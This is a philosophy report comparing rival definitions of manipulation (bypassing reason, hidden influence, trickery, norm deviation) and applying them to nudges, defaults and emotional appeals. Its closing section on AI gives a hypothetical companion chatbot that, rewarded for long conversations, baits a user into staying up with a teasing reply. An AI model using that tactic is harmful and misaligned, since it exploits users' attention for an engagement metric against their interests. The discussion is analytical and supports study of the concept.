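# How rival definitions of manipulation classify nudges, defaults and emotional appeals

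## What must a definition of manipulation decide?

Todd (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Manipulation*, groups manipulation with coercion and rational persuasion as ways of influencing what people do, and notes that it seems morally suspect in a way that rational persuasion does not. The practice is ancient, but according to Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, the word was first recorded in English in its psychological sense in 1828, and philosophers began publishing papers on its meaning only in the 1970s. Much of the recent interest comes from worries about manipulation online and through other technology. Anyone who wants to forbid an AI system to manipulate its users, for example, needs a way to tell whether it has.

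The influencer is the person, organisation or system that exerts an influence, and the target is the person influenced. In the literature on free will, "manipulation" usually means the total reprogramming of a person's mind, which is a separate subject.

### Between persuasion and coercion

Rational persuasion gives the target reasons to weigh, while coercion leaves the target no acceptable alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) illustrates what lies between them with a case from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A physician lets a patient know that he will be upset if she does not take a drug. She is not convinced that the drug is the best course, and she could refuse, though it would be awkward. She takes it because she wants to stay on good terms with him. Faden and her co-authors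 count this as manipulation.

The encyclopedia lists more tactics that Irving might use after failing to give Tonya reasons for doing what he wants. He might charm her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, warn her that her friends will scorn her, nag her, or undermine her trust in her own judgement until she relies on his. People could reasonably call any of these manipulation, but it depends on the details. For example, if Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, making her feel guilty about it may not be manipulative.

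Defining manipulation as any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion makes the category far too broad. As Cohen points out, a person who smiles at a clerk to get better service, or dresses well for a job interview, influences someone without offering an argument, but nobody would normally call either of them a manipulator. Cohen's own handling of the example shows how unclear the boundary is. His chapter opens with a list of manipulations in an ordinary morning, including setting an alarm clock ten minutes fast to create false urgency and choosing clothes to impress people at work. A few pages later, he treats dressing well for an interview as plain good sense. He is aware of the tension, and allows that the same behaviour can be manipulative under some descriptions.

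The line between manipulation and coercion is no clearer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion stipulates a narrow sense of the word that excludes mere disapproval, emotional manipulation and wheedling. So the two neighbouring concepts don't settle which influences between them are manipulative. A definition has to name some positive feature that manipulative influences share. Four candidates are that the influence bypasses rational deliberation, that the target is unaware of it, that it is a kind of trickery, and that it makes the target think or feel in ways that fall short of the relevant norms.

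### What manipulation is, and when it is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates two questions about manipulation. The identification question is which influences are manipulative. The evaluation question is whether manipulation is always immoral and, if not, when and why it is immoral. Sunstein (2025) addresses the evaluation question in *Evaluating Manipulation*, arguing that manipulation is wrong because it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity, and because it displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. Someone could accept both reasons and still not know whether a given phone setting is manipulative.

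The two questions can also have different answers for the same act. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, now an FBI interrogator, uses one of his tactics to learn where it is. His behaviour still looks like manipulation, but it also looks justified. Conversely, showing that an influence benefits the target does not settle whether it wrongs her.

The simpler option is a moralized definition, which makes wrongness part of the meaning of "manipulation", just as "murder" means wrongful homicide. Few philosophers want such a definition. Allen Wood's "Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation" (2014), which the encyclopedia quotes, makes the best-known case against it. Wood argues that if we want to condemn something on better grounds than our own dislike of it, we have to point to "objective facts about a situation" that justify the condemnation, and that words like "manipulation"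 help us do this only if they refer to such facts. Under a moralized definition, we would have to settle that an influence is wrong before we could call it manipulative, so we could not then cite its being manipulative as our reason for thinking it wrong.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, apply the argument to social media. Someone who asks what is wrong with social media learns something from the answer that it can be manipulative. If badness were already part of the meaning of "manipulative", the answer would still describe the influence a little, but as a moral explanation it would mostly repeat the complaint. Jongepier and Klenk also retell Wood's example of a politician who silences a heckler by skilful manipulation instead of having security remove him, which we might well applaud. The example is weaker evidence against the moralized definition than the argument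 about explanation, because a defender of that definition can reply that the politician committed a small wrong to avoid a larger one.

One can follow Wood's advice and still think manipulation is bad. According to the encyclopedia, his target is fully moralized definitions, and a definition based on deception, for example, can help explain manipulation's bad name without containing the word "wrong". Robert Noggle went further in *Manipulative Actions* (1996). He treated the concept and its moral status as two puzzles, and set out to solve both with one analysis that would show why all manipulative action is blameworthy. He meant the blame to follow from the analysis without being built into the definition.

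For someone who has to check a system, the point is more than tidiness. Two terms help here. A predicate is a condition that is either true or false of each case, for example "this influence is manipulative". A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, against which somebody can check it. "The assistant must not manipulate its users" works as a specification only if the predicate inside it gives a verdict case by case. Now read the sentence as "the assistant must not influence its users wrongfully". Two testers with identical records of what the assistant did, but with different ethical views, could return opposite results, and no closer look at the records would settle the matter between them. (A predicate is also stricter than ordinary speech, in which we happily call someone a bit manipulative.)

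A definition that leaves out moral judgement must still decide whether to focus on the victim or the influencer. In *Manipulation*, a review of the volume that contains Wood's essay, Harrison (2015) describes Wood's account as focused on the victim, with manipulation making some of a person's alternatives less attractive without removing them. Circumstances can do this as well as people can, so there can be manipulation without a manipulator. Marcia Baron, in the same volume, focuses on the influencer and requires intent, though an intent to influence someone, pursued recklessly, can be enough. The two approaches will often agree about human influencers but may disagree about software, whose intentions are disputed.

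### Nudges and defaults

Many of the hardest cases come from public policy, and the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein supplied the vocabulary for them. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein (2008) imagine a director of school catering, Carolyn, who finds she can raise or lower the consumption of many foods by as much as 25 percent just by rearranging the display. Carolyn controls the choice architecture, which is the way options are arranged and presented to the person choosing. In *Choice Architecture*, Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012) observe that some of its features can influence choosers who do not notice them.

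A nudge is a feature of choice architecture that changes behaviour predictably without removing options or changing incentives much. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Fruit at eye level is a nudge, and a ban on junk food is not. A default is the option that takes effect if the person does nothing, like the ringtone that comes with a new phone. Thaler and Sunstein report that many people stick with defaults even when far more is at stake than a ringtone. (Whether designers can avoid setting defaults, and what would follow if they cannot, is a dispute of its own.)

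Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging—and Beyond*, noticed an inconsistency in the original definition of a nudge, which describes it sometimes as an aspect of the choice architecture and sometimes as an intervention on it. They prefer the second reading, under which a default that an engineer left in place by accident is not a nudge, because nobody was trying to steer anyone.

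Barton and Grüne-Yanoff also sort nudges by how the nudges work. Some trigger heuristics, which are quick rules of judgement based on only a few cues. Others block heuristics, as a compulsory cooling-off period before a purchase does. Others simply inform, like a sign warning that a river is dangerous to swim in. A nudge can belong to more than one group. For example, a shocking health warning on a tobacco packet both informs the smoker and exploits a heuristic. We therefore learn rather little about whether something is manipulative from knowing that it is a nudge. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff place nudges on a continuum between rational persuasion and coercion, according to how easily the target could do otherwise. Philosophers look for manipulation in the same region.

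### Clear cases and borderline cases

The usual way to test a definition of manipulation is the method of cases, which Jongepier and Klenk describe in a chapter of their volume *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*. One proposes a set of conditions and checks whether they classify particular examples correctly. The most familiar example is Iago, the paradigm of a manipulator in the volume's introduction. To make Othello believe, falsely, that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful, Iago plants a handkerchief that Othello had given her among the belongings of one of Othello's confidants. Othello finds it and draws the conclusion Iago wanted.

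A definition of manipulation that excluded Iago would be seriously flawed, but he is little help in choosing between definitions because he has nearly every feature that anyone has proposed. He conceals what he is doing, plants a belief he knows to be false, and arouses in Othello a jealousy that has no basis in fact. A very literal version of "bypassing reason" might exclude him, since Othello does reason, badly, from the evidence in front of him. The other definitions all count Iago as a manipulator, so his case doesn't show which of his features each one relies on. Definitions can differ on a borderline case because it has only some of those features.

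The exact boundary of manipulation seems to matter little for studying it in general. Jongepier and Klenk quote Sophie Grace Chappell making a similar point about epiphanies. She says that little depends on where exactly we draw the concept's boundaries, and that geologists study mountains without a strict definition of one. The boundary matters more to someone who has to say whether a product meets a specification, because software produces defaults, vivid wording and personalised advice every day, and a tester who could recognise only clear manipulators like Iago could say little about them.

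A more awkward problem with the method of cases is that it depends on intuitions. Jongepier and Klenk ask whose intuitions these are, and mention the worry that published analyses reflect the views of philosophers from Western, educated, rich societies. The problem is worse in borderline cases, where people's intuitions are weakest and most likely to conflict, so it would be rash to reject a definition because it gives an odd verdict on one of them. Borderline cases have a more modest use that requires no intuitions. One can change a single fact in a case and see whether the verdict under a given definition changes too. If it does, the definition depends on that fact, and one can then ask whether a tester could ever find it out.

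### Four test cases

Nobody in the following cases lies, makes a threat or takes an option away.

1. An app ships with data sharing switched on. Users can switch it off in the settings, and most never do.
2. A smoker sees a graphic account of what lung cancer does to a patient. Everything in it is true, and the people who made it hope that it will frighten her into quitting.
3. An office canteen puts the fruit at eye level so that staff will eat more of it. One employee approves of the arrangement, including its effect on her own lunches.
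4. A saver tells an AI assistant how much money she wants to have when she retires. From then on the assistant steers her towards that goal whenever she asks it about her finances.

These descriptions leave out a lot. We do not know whether the app's maker expected users to notice the setting, or whether the smoker ends up more frightened than her risk warrants. The employee may have approved moving the fruit beforehand or months afterwards, with or without knowing the reason. The assistant might steer by showing the arithmetic or by putting the option it favours at the top of every list.

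## What does each of the four definitions say?

Philosophers usually define manipulation in a sentence or two, and a single word, such as "easily" or "deliberately", can greatly affect which cases count. To compare the four accounts, we can rewrite each as a test that takes certain facts about a case as inputs and returns a verdict. Let *m* stand for the influence, meaning whatever the influencer says, does or arranges. Let *s* stand for the state of mind, such as a belief, desire, emotion or focus of attention, that *m* produces in the target or that the influencer intends it to produce. A few more letters will stand for the facts that decide the verdict. None of the philosophers below uses this notation, and some of them might object to the simplification.

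### Bypassing reason

People who contrast manipulation with rational persuasion often say that manipulation "bypasses" reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that they do not always make clear whether they mean this as a definition or just as something true of manipulation. As a definition, it depends only on whether *D* is true, where *D* is the claim that *m* works through the target's rational deliberation.

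> Bypassing test: *m* is manipulative if and only if *D* is false.

It is hard to say what would make *D* false. On a strict reading, *D* is false only if the target does not deliberate at all between the influence and the action. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, takes his examples of this from the literature on free will. In one, from Alfred Mele, a dean who wants an academic called Beth to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her into becoming a highly motivated scholar. Subliminal advertising would be a more everyday example if it worked as people imagine, but according to the encyclopedia, popular accounts wildly exaggerate its power.

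Hardly any ordinary manipulation is like this. Suppose Irving sends Tonya on a guilt trip by repeatedly telling her how hurt he will be if she goes ahead with her plan. She thinks it over, gives his feelings a good deal of weight, and changes her mind. She has deliberated, so *D* is true, and on the strict reading Irving has not manipulated her. According to the encyclopedia, the strict reading would exclude all ten tactics on its list, including gaslighting and emotional blackmail. It therefore leaves out most of what people call manipulation.

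A weaker version of the bypassing account requires only that *m* bypass the target's *conscious* reasoning. For example, patients seem more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90 percent of people survive it than if they hear that 10 percent die. They may deliberate carefully in either case, but they do not consciously consider the effect of the wording. The weaker version is therefore a form of the covert-influence account, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

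On the loosest reading, *D* is false whenever something non-rational plays a part in the target's decision. The usual source for this is Joseph Raz, who wrote in the 1980s that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". ("Perverts" arguably requires more than a non-rational ingredient, but the encyclopedia develops the idea this way.) Guilt trips now count as manipulation, because Tonya's decision rests partly on guilt where it should rest on reasons.

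Unfortunately, dressing well for a job interview also fits this definition, because a smart suit worn once gives the interviewers almost no evidence of what the candidate is like on an ordinary working day. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill likewise objects that Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's definition is too broad. They define psychological manipulation as influence that works by changing mental processes other than those involved in understanding, which would cover anyone who asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way. Even an appeal to the Golden Rule is suspect on the loose reading, because it invites us to imagine how it would feel to be on the receiving end.

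A defender of the loose reading could accept these verdicts and call the interview suit a harmless kind of manipulation. But then we need to know what separates the harmless kind from the rest, which is most of what we wanted a definition for. The defender could instead count some emotional responses as part of reasoning well, so that *D* is true when a person acts on an emotion that suits her situation. This is more plausible, but we must then know which emotional appeals are legitimate before we can apply the test.

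### Manipulating someone with good reasons

Gorin argues that no repair of this kind will work. He criticizes what he calls the dominant view, that manipulation always either bypasses *or subverts* a person's rational capacities, meaning the abilities to revise her beliefs logically, to weigh her options against her beliefs and values, and to act on her conclusions. He proposes a meaning for "subvert", finds a case of manipulation that does not fit it, and then tries a broader meaning.

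It is easy to show that manipulation need not bypass these capacities. Gorin imagines a politician who privately doubts the existence of God but quotes Scripture at every rally to attract religious conservatives. His plan works only because the voters can draw an inference from what he says, so he has not bypassed their reasoning, though he does seem to have subverted it.

Subverting someone's reasoning might mean interfering with it, as officials do when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill that will enrich their patrons. Gorin replies that some manipulators only take advantage of an existing flaw. For example, Ms. Jackson, who is ninety and has at most six months to live, insists on an expensive treatment for a minor ailment. Her doctor has already decided not to provide it. To spare her feelings, he tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive the treatment,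 rather than that 90 percent do, and she "refuses" it. The doctor takes advantage of how she responds to the wording, but what he tells her is true and he does nothing to impair her reasoning.

We could say instead that he stopped her rational capacities from serving their function, which is to help her achieve her own ends. Gorin answers with the case of Jacques, who is convinced that life would not be worth living without God. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. Given what Jacques believed and valued, his reasoning served its function. One might reply that its real function was to guide him towards what he had good reason to do, and that he had no good reason to die.

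Gorin's last cases involve targets who have good reasons. In one, Trust Me, I intend to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time. To win your trust, I spend the two months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments. Then I have to leave the country, and I never tell the lie. Gorin thinks I was manipulating you all along, even though you reasoned well and from good reasons.

The earlier cases are very effective against the strict reading, but Trust Me is less secure. Gorin says that you had no reason to withhold your trust, because the lie never came. But a person who is planning an enormous lie is a bad person to trust, whether or not he gets the chance to tell it, so one could argue that I did lead you into a mistake about me. The same objection applies to his other example, a presidential candidate who argues persuasively for popular policies solely to win office so that she can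 cut emissions, which most of her voters oppose. Even if the popular policies are the right ones, her voters lacked a fact that mattered to their choice. However, this reply does not rescue the bypassing test, because it explains the manipulation by what the influencer kept hidden, and *D* contains nothing about that.

### Hidden influence

Alan Ware, a political theorist, gave an early version of the covert-influence account in 1981. In Barnhill's paraphrase, Ware's manipulator arranges someone's environment to change his choice, and succeeds without that person's knowing or understanding what is going on. The version most people now discuss comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". They count an influence as hidden if the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it if she tried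 to understand what was affecting her decision. Let *A* be the claim that she is aware of the influence *m*, and *E* the claim that she could easily become aware of it.

> Covert-influence test: *m* is manipulative only if *A* and *E* are both false.

The test uses "only if" rather than "if and only if" because, as Klenk argues in a paper of his own on online manipulation, many hidden influences are innocent. A nurse who assists at your operation affects you without your noticing, but she isn't manipulating you. Klenk therefore treats hiddenness as a necessary condition, meaning one that every case of manipulation satisfies, and leaves room for others. If he is right, the test can rule out manipulation but can't establish it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's slogan sounds more like a complete definition, and with "if and only if" the test would classify many more influences as manipulation.

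Without condition *E*, a target could turn any influence into a hidden one by not paying attention. The condition also lets an influencer avoid manipulating the target by making the influence easy to discover. But "easily" is a matter of degree, and two testers could set the threshold in different places. It is also unclear what the target has to be aware of. A shopper can see the sweets next to the till without realising that their position makes her more likely to buy them. Ware's phrase about knowledge and understanding suggests that seeing the sweets is not enough.

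Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's definition also requires success. Klenk quotes them as saying that manipulators have, strictly speaking, succeeded only when the target is "unaware of their machinations", so a scheme that the target sees through is only an attempt. Whether someone has been manipulated therefore depends on their awareness. An app's maker could send the same message to two users and manipulate only the one who knew less about such messages.

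The covert-influence account is attractive because it handles framing effects and other influences that exploit automatic habits of thought, as well as older methods that rely on stealth, like misdirection and gaslighting. Klenk adds that it avoids a dilemma about where manipulation ends and coercion begins. If the target can see the influence and willingly goes along with it, it is hard to say what is wrong with it, but if she goes along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Neither case seems to be manipulation. The dilemma does not arise when the influence is hidden, as the covert-influence account requires.

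Klenk nonetheless rejects the account, because people often manipulate each other openly. Nagging is hard to miss, and teenagers who want a friend to smoke don't hide it. In one of Barnhill's examples, Janice has booked a holiday and her father Mike spends a weekend telling her how sick with fear her parents will be if she goes. She feels terrible and cancels. Barnhill points out that Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what her father is doing and how, and still give in, and concludes that concealment is only a favourite technique of manipulators. In a nastier case of Gorin's, which Klenk also quotes, a recovering alcoholic is competing with a colleague for a promotion. The colleague keeps openly drinking in front of her and offering her drinks until she relapses and loses the job.

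According to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would answer that open influences are either coercion or persuasion, though perhaps persuasion by bad reasons. This is consistent, and it might be acceptable to someone who only wants a term for a certain danger in digital technology. But it is hard to believe as an account of what "manipulation" means. The colleague with the drinks did not force anyone to do anything, and it would be strange to say he persuaded her.

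Other philosophers hold that a manipulator conceals her intention, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad (2019) holds that she always projects intentions that differ from her real ones. Gregory Whitfield (2020) holds that she uses methods that obscure her intentions and let her deny them. Under both definitions, Janice's father can manipulate her even if she knows he is trying to influence her, as long as she is wrong, or could be kept guessing, about his aim. For this version, we would replace *A* and *E* with a single input for whether the influencer disguises her aim or keeps it deniable.

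Iago fits the revised account very well because Othello takes him for a friend, but the nagging teenager doesn't fit it, since her parents know she wants a new phone and she would be annoyed if they thought she didn't. Whitfield requires only that she could plausibly deny her intention, but as noted in the encyclopedia, it isn't obvious that nagging works, or counts as manipulation, only when the nagger has some deniability.

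### Trickery

To deceive someone is to trick her into a false belief. The trickery account extends this to other mental states that can go wrong. Its best-known statement is in *Manipulative Actions*, where Noggle compares a manipulator to someone who operates the levers of a machine. The levers are the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to the ones that are relevant to her situation. Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the circumstances and draw her attention to what is important in them. Manipulative action, Noggle writes, is "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms". (He adds in a note that he means violating them *more than they already do*, since few of us have ideal beliefs, desires or emotions to begin with.)

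This definition covers many cases that involve no lies. In one example, Paul dislikes Mary and tries to make their friend Peter angry with her for having to cancel a picnic, although the cancellation calls for a little sadness at most. In another, Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food and it is Gretel's turn to choose the restaurant. She already knows what he wants, and he is trying to make his preference weigh more with her than it should. According to one story, B. F. Skinner's students conditioned him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door. If the story is true, they gave him a desire to move that had nothing to do with any reason he thought he had.

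Noggle considers judging the ideal settings by an objective standard, the target's own standard or the influencer's standard, and he chooses the influencer's. He gives two reasons. The first is a parallel with lying. If I tell you something I believe is false, I have lied, even if it later turns out to be true. Similarly, I act manipulatively if I try to move you away from what *I* take to be ideal for you, even if I am wrong about that. The second reason is practical. We can hardly forbid people to manipulate if they can't tell when they are doing it, and an influencer can at least consult her own view of what the target should think and feel.

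Let *J* be the claim that the influencer judges *s* to be faulty for the target.

> Under the trickery test, *m* is manipulative if and only if the influencer uses *m* to produce *s* in the target, and *J* is true.

This test doesn't require *m* to work, so Paul has acted manipulatively even if Peter goes on liking Mary. Barnhill objects that "manipulate" is a success term, like "persuade", but that is easy to fix by adding that *s* must actually come about. The test doesn't depend on the method either. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit the patient's own view of what he should do is providing therapy, according to Noggle, while Skinner's students were manipulating him with much the same technique.

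Noggle's definition depends on the influencer's beliefs, which are hard to find out. In Noggle's example, Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith manipulated Jones, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones should be, how angry he thinks Jones already is, and what effect he expects his words to have. Noggle concludes that we would do better to ask people to examine their own intentions than to set up a system of blame and punishment.

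Claudia Mills published a closely related account in 1995, in an essay on politics. She says a manipulator knowingly offers "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". Mills, too, judges the fault by the influencer's standard. In the test, *s* is the acceptance of a reason, and *J* is the influencer's knowledge that the reason is bad. The two accounts largely agree about the manipulation of beliefs. But Noggle points out that Mills's account cannot deal with cases like the conditioned lecturer, where nobody offers any reasons. Barnhill makes the same point with the example of a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house because the smell, which is not an argument, will make buyers keener.

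Gorin finds a tension in Mills's account. She says that manipulators judge reasons by how well they work, not by how good they are. If so, they should be happy to use good reasons whenever those work better, as the manipulator does in Gorin's example "Trust Me", and then they are not disguising anything bad as good. Gorin raises a similar objection to Noggle. He also believes Noggle has overlooked paternalistic manipulation, in which people manipulate others into doing what the manipulator sincerely thinks is best for them.

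The objection about paternalism seems weaker than Gorin suggests, because Noggle's norms apply to states of mind, not to behaviour. Suppose a father exaggerates the dangers of motorcycles until his son is too terrified to buy one. The father thinks that not buying one is the right choice, but he knows that the terror is excessive. *J* is true of the terror, so he has acted manipulatively under Noggle's definition. Paternalistic influence falls outside the definition only when the paternalist approves of the state of mind as well as the choice.

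Open nagging is a problem here too, as are charm and emotional blackmail, because it is not clear that they work by giving the target a faulty state of mind. Some philosophers hold that non-coercive pressure is manipulative in its own right, but the four test cases do not turn on pressure accounts, because nobody in them nags, sulks or otherwise makes it costly for the target to refuse. (Noggle's more recent "mistake account" is an attempt to bring trickery and pressure together, whereas Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions will capture manipulation.)

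### Falling short of the norms

Philosophers often put the trickery and norm-deviation accounts in a single family. The encyclopedia does so, and treats the question of whose standard to use as a disagreement within that family. This report separates them because the choice of standard makes such a difference to the verdicts. Under the trickery account, the relevant standard for judging the target's state of mind is the influencer's, while under the norm-deviation account it is whatever standard really applies to that state, whether or not the influencer knows about it. Let *F* be the claim that *s* in fact falls short of the standard that really applies.

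> Norm-deviation test: *m* is manipulative if and only if *m* produces *s* in the target, and *F* is true.

Suppose a volunteer who advises elderly people on home security believes that burglars are everywhere. He tells a widow one true story after another until she is afraid to sleep without an expensive alarm, and she buys one. Burglaries in her neighbourhood are extremely rare. The volunteer earns nothing from the sale and would be horrified to learn that he had frightened her needlessly. Because he thinks her fear is appropriate, *J* is false and he has not manipulated her under the trickery account. He has manipulated her under the norm-deviation account, since her fear is far out of proportion to the risk, which makes *F* true.

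We get four combinations by varying what the volunteer thinks of the widow's fear and what it is really like. In each, he means to frighten her and succeeds.

| The volunteer thinks her fear is | Her fear is in fact | Trickery account | Norm-deviation account |
|---|---|---|---|
| fitting | fitting | not manipulative | not manipulative |
| fitting | excessive | not manipulative | manipulative |
| excessive | fitting | manipulative | not manipulative |
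| excessive | excessive | manipulative | manipulative |

The accounts classify a case differently whenever the influencer is mistaken about the target. For example, if an influencer believes burglaries are rare but tries to cause a panic about them on a street where burglars are in fact at work, the influencer is a manipulator only under the trickery account.

The norm-deviation test is simpler than anything its sympathisers have proposed. Jason Hanna (2015) comes closest. He suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, involves the intentional use of non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse", and he measures "worse" objectively. The volunteer probably meets this description, because he used frightening stories intentionally and they made the widow's thinking worse, although he did not intend that effect.

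Moti Gorin proposed in 2018 that manipulation is a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons". Roughly, an influence tracks reasons if it leads people to do something because there is good reason to do it. Gorin intends this definition to cover manipulators who use good arguments, because they don't care whether the arguments are good. But the word "deliberately" seems to exclude the volunteer, who tried to track the widow's reasons and failed.

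Massimo Renzo (2025) also denies that manipulators have to bypass anything. On his definition, they exploit a person's capacity to act on reasons, and intentionally interfere with her efforts to respond to those reasons "in order to induce them to fall short". She can fall short by not doing what she has reason to do, or by doing it for the wrong reason. The second possibility is a useful addition because it means that someone can manipulate you into the right choice. Whether the volunteer counts as a manipulator depends on how we read "in order to". If a manipulator must see the result *as* a failure, the volunteer does not count as one, and Renzo's definition is close to Noggle's. If a manipulator only has to aim at a result that is in fact a failure, the volunteer does count.

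### Barnhill's self-interest clause

Anne Barnhill started from Noggle's definition and decided it was too broad. In one of her draft's fictional cases about George W. Bush, an adviser tells the president that tough-looking decisions, including invading a country, will get him re-elected. Invading a country to get re-elected is excessively selfish, and presumably the adviser knows this, so he has moved the president away from the ideal. But Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice.

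In Barnhill's view, a nurse manipulates a stubborn patient when she gets him to take his heart medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg, even though this is very much in his interests. Barnhill therefore doesn't require that manipulation make the target act against her own interests. Her 2014 definition instead restricts the kind of failing involved. A manipulator acts directly on what someone believes, wants or feels, and makes her fall short of the relevant ideals in a way that is either "typically not in her self-interest" or likely to work against her on this occasion. Giving in to flirtation typically doesn't serve a person's interests, even though it served the patient's. Excessive selfishness is also a failing, but it typically does serve a person's interests.

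The second half of the clause covers failings that don't usually harm a person but are likely to in the present case. Barnhill imagines an adviser who secretly works for the president's opponent and stokes a rivalry that usually helps the president but will make him look terrible in a debate. The word "directly" excludes a father who slips his daughter a drug to make her more agreeable, which is awful, but Barnhill would not call it manipulation. To turn her definition into a test, we would add an input to *F* for whether failings of this kind usually harm the person who has them or are likely to harm her here.

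It isn't entirely clear whose ideals Barnhill means. In the draft, she measures the shortfall by the manipulator's ideals and requires that he act intentionally. The published sentence, as the encyclopedia quotes it, includes neither requirement, so she appears here rather than alongside Noggle. According to the encyclopedia, she also thinks we use the word "manipulation" inconsistently on this point. Werner reads her as combining the influencer's standard with the target's objective interests.

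Barnhill's example of Janice and Mike changed between the draft and the published version. In the draft, Mike's real objection to the holiday is that it costs too much, and he makes Janice feel guilty about her parents' fears for her safety. Barnhill stipulates that Mike regards this guilt as excessive. In the published version, which Klenk quotes, Mike really does think that the destination is dangerous and that it is *appropriate* for Janice to feel extremely guilty, so *J*, which was true in the draft, is now false. Both versions are counterexamples to the covert-influence account. The published one is also a counterexample to Noggle's, if we agree with Barnhill that Mike is still manipulating his daughter.

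### Against the influencer's standard

Noggle saw that sincere influencers would be a difficulty for his definition. He accepts that a racist who stirs up racial fears does not manipulate anyone if he sincerely believes those fears are reasonable. We can still condemn him for being a racist, and he may be worse than a manipulator who only pretends to be racist.

Werner thinks other cases make this consequence much harder to accept. In one, a racist school principal speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group to make her feel insecure and afraid. He sincerely believes that she ought to be afraid, because fear reminds her of her place. He might even want to stop her from thinking clearly, and believe that this is ideal for her too. In another case, Egon is convinced that the ideal state for everybody else is whatever suits him. He lies to people and plays on their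 feelings whenever it is useful, and by his own standard he has never led anyone astray.

Egon is an extreme case, but Werner's point also applies to ordinary selfishness. Most of us are a little biased about what is good for other people, usually in our own favour. Noggle's definition implies that the more self-serving a person's ideas about others become, the less often he manipulates them, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Noggle could answer that such people are guilty of something other than manipulation, as he does with the racist. That answer seems fair for a child who sulks because he honestly believes he deserves more attention. It is much less convincing for Egon, since treating other people as equipment is close to what Noggle himself says manipulators do.

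Werner also argues that Noggle's definition counts innocent influence as manipulation. Suppose that the principal, out of professional habit, is for once helpful and informative towards the student, while still believing that she would be better off uneducated. By his own standard he has moved her away from her ideal state, so the definition would seem to make his teaching manipulative. This objection depends on how Werner restates the definition. In his version, the manipulator *intentionally influences* someone's attitudes so that they conform less closely to the influencer's ideal, whereas Noggle speaks of an *attempt* to make them fall short of it. A principal who is kind out of habit is hardly attempting to do that, so Noggle may escape the objection.

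A further problem arises even for someone who wants to judge her own conduct by the account. To avoid manipulating you, I have to ask what I think is ideal for you. I could imagine myself in your position with my own values, but that might tell me little about what is good for you. Or I could imagine having your values as well, but then I am no longer applying my own standard. Werner objects that Noggle requires the ideal to be both mine and an ideal for you, without explaining how to combine the two. That undermines one of Noggle's main reasons for choosing the influencer's standard, that influencers would know when they were manipulating.

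In 2018 Noggle suggested keeping the influencer's standard for judging whether a particular person is guilty of acting manipulatively, and using an objective one for questions of public policy, such as whether health workers should use nudges. Werner replies that we would then have two concepts with one name and nothing to connect them.

### Against the objective standard

Noggle doubted that there is an objective standard to apply, at least for emotions. Reasonable people disagree about whether an insult calls for anger or mere annoyance, and nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a decision. This does not matter much for some states of mind, such as the widow's belief about burglaries, which we can check against police figures. It is harder to decide how much fear a given risk of burglary deserves, and we can't do that from the figures alone.

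Werner raises a different worry about Hanna's norm-deviation account. Suppose an influencer and a target have both thought carefully about how the target should feel, and they agree. If both are wrong, the account implies that the influencer manipulates the target, even though neither would describe it that way. Werner finds this counterintuitive. It is perhaps less so if we separate manipulating someone from being to blame for it, as Hanna does.

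The definitions based on reasons face a form of the same difficulty. The encyclopedia points out that there are many kinds of reasons, including moral reasons, prudential reasons, and reasons that depend on what a person believes rather than on what is true. Suppose a friend flatters Tonya into giving up her only free weekend to work for a charity. She may have had a strong moral reason to go and a strong prudential reason to stay home and rest. Whether the flattery made her fall short depends on which kind of reason the definition uses.

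## How have the definitions been rewritten for AI systems?

Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot by rewarding it more the longer a conversation lasts. A user types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it has just noticed something surprising about her, and she stays for another half hour. Many people would call this manipulation. But under the trickery test, the reply is manipulative only if *J* is true, which means that the influencer judges the user's new state of mind (here, her curiosity) to be faulty, and it is far from clear that a chatbot makes judgments at all.

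The other three tests use facts about the target or the norms that apply to her, so in principle they work as well for software as for people. But many of the published definitions behind them also mention the influencer's mind. Whitfield's manipulator, for example, obscures her intentions, and Hanna's intentionally uses non-rational means. Researchers who want a definition for AI systems have had to remove the reference to the influencer's mind or replace it with something measurable.

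### Do AI systems have intentions?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, a preprint that *Philosophical Studies* later published, identifies two difficulties in attributing mental states to AI systems. The first is that whether present systems have beliefs, intentions or any other mental states is highly controversial. The second is that even if everyone agreed that they had some, it would be hard to say which ones a particular system had, because we can't rely on the inborn talent for reading minds, the introspection and the thousands of years of experience with one another that help us understand other people. Tarsney thinks beliefs may be easier to identify than desires and intentions, because researchers were already making progress on detecting when a language model's output departs from what it "believes".

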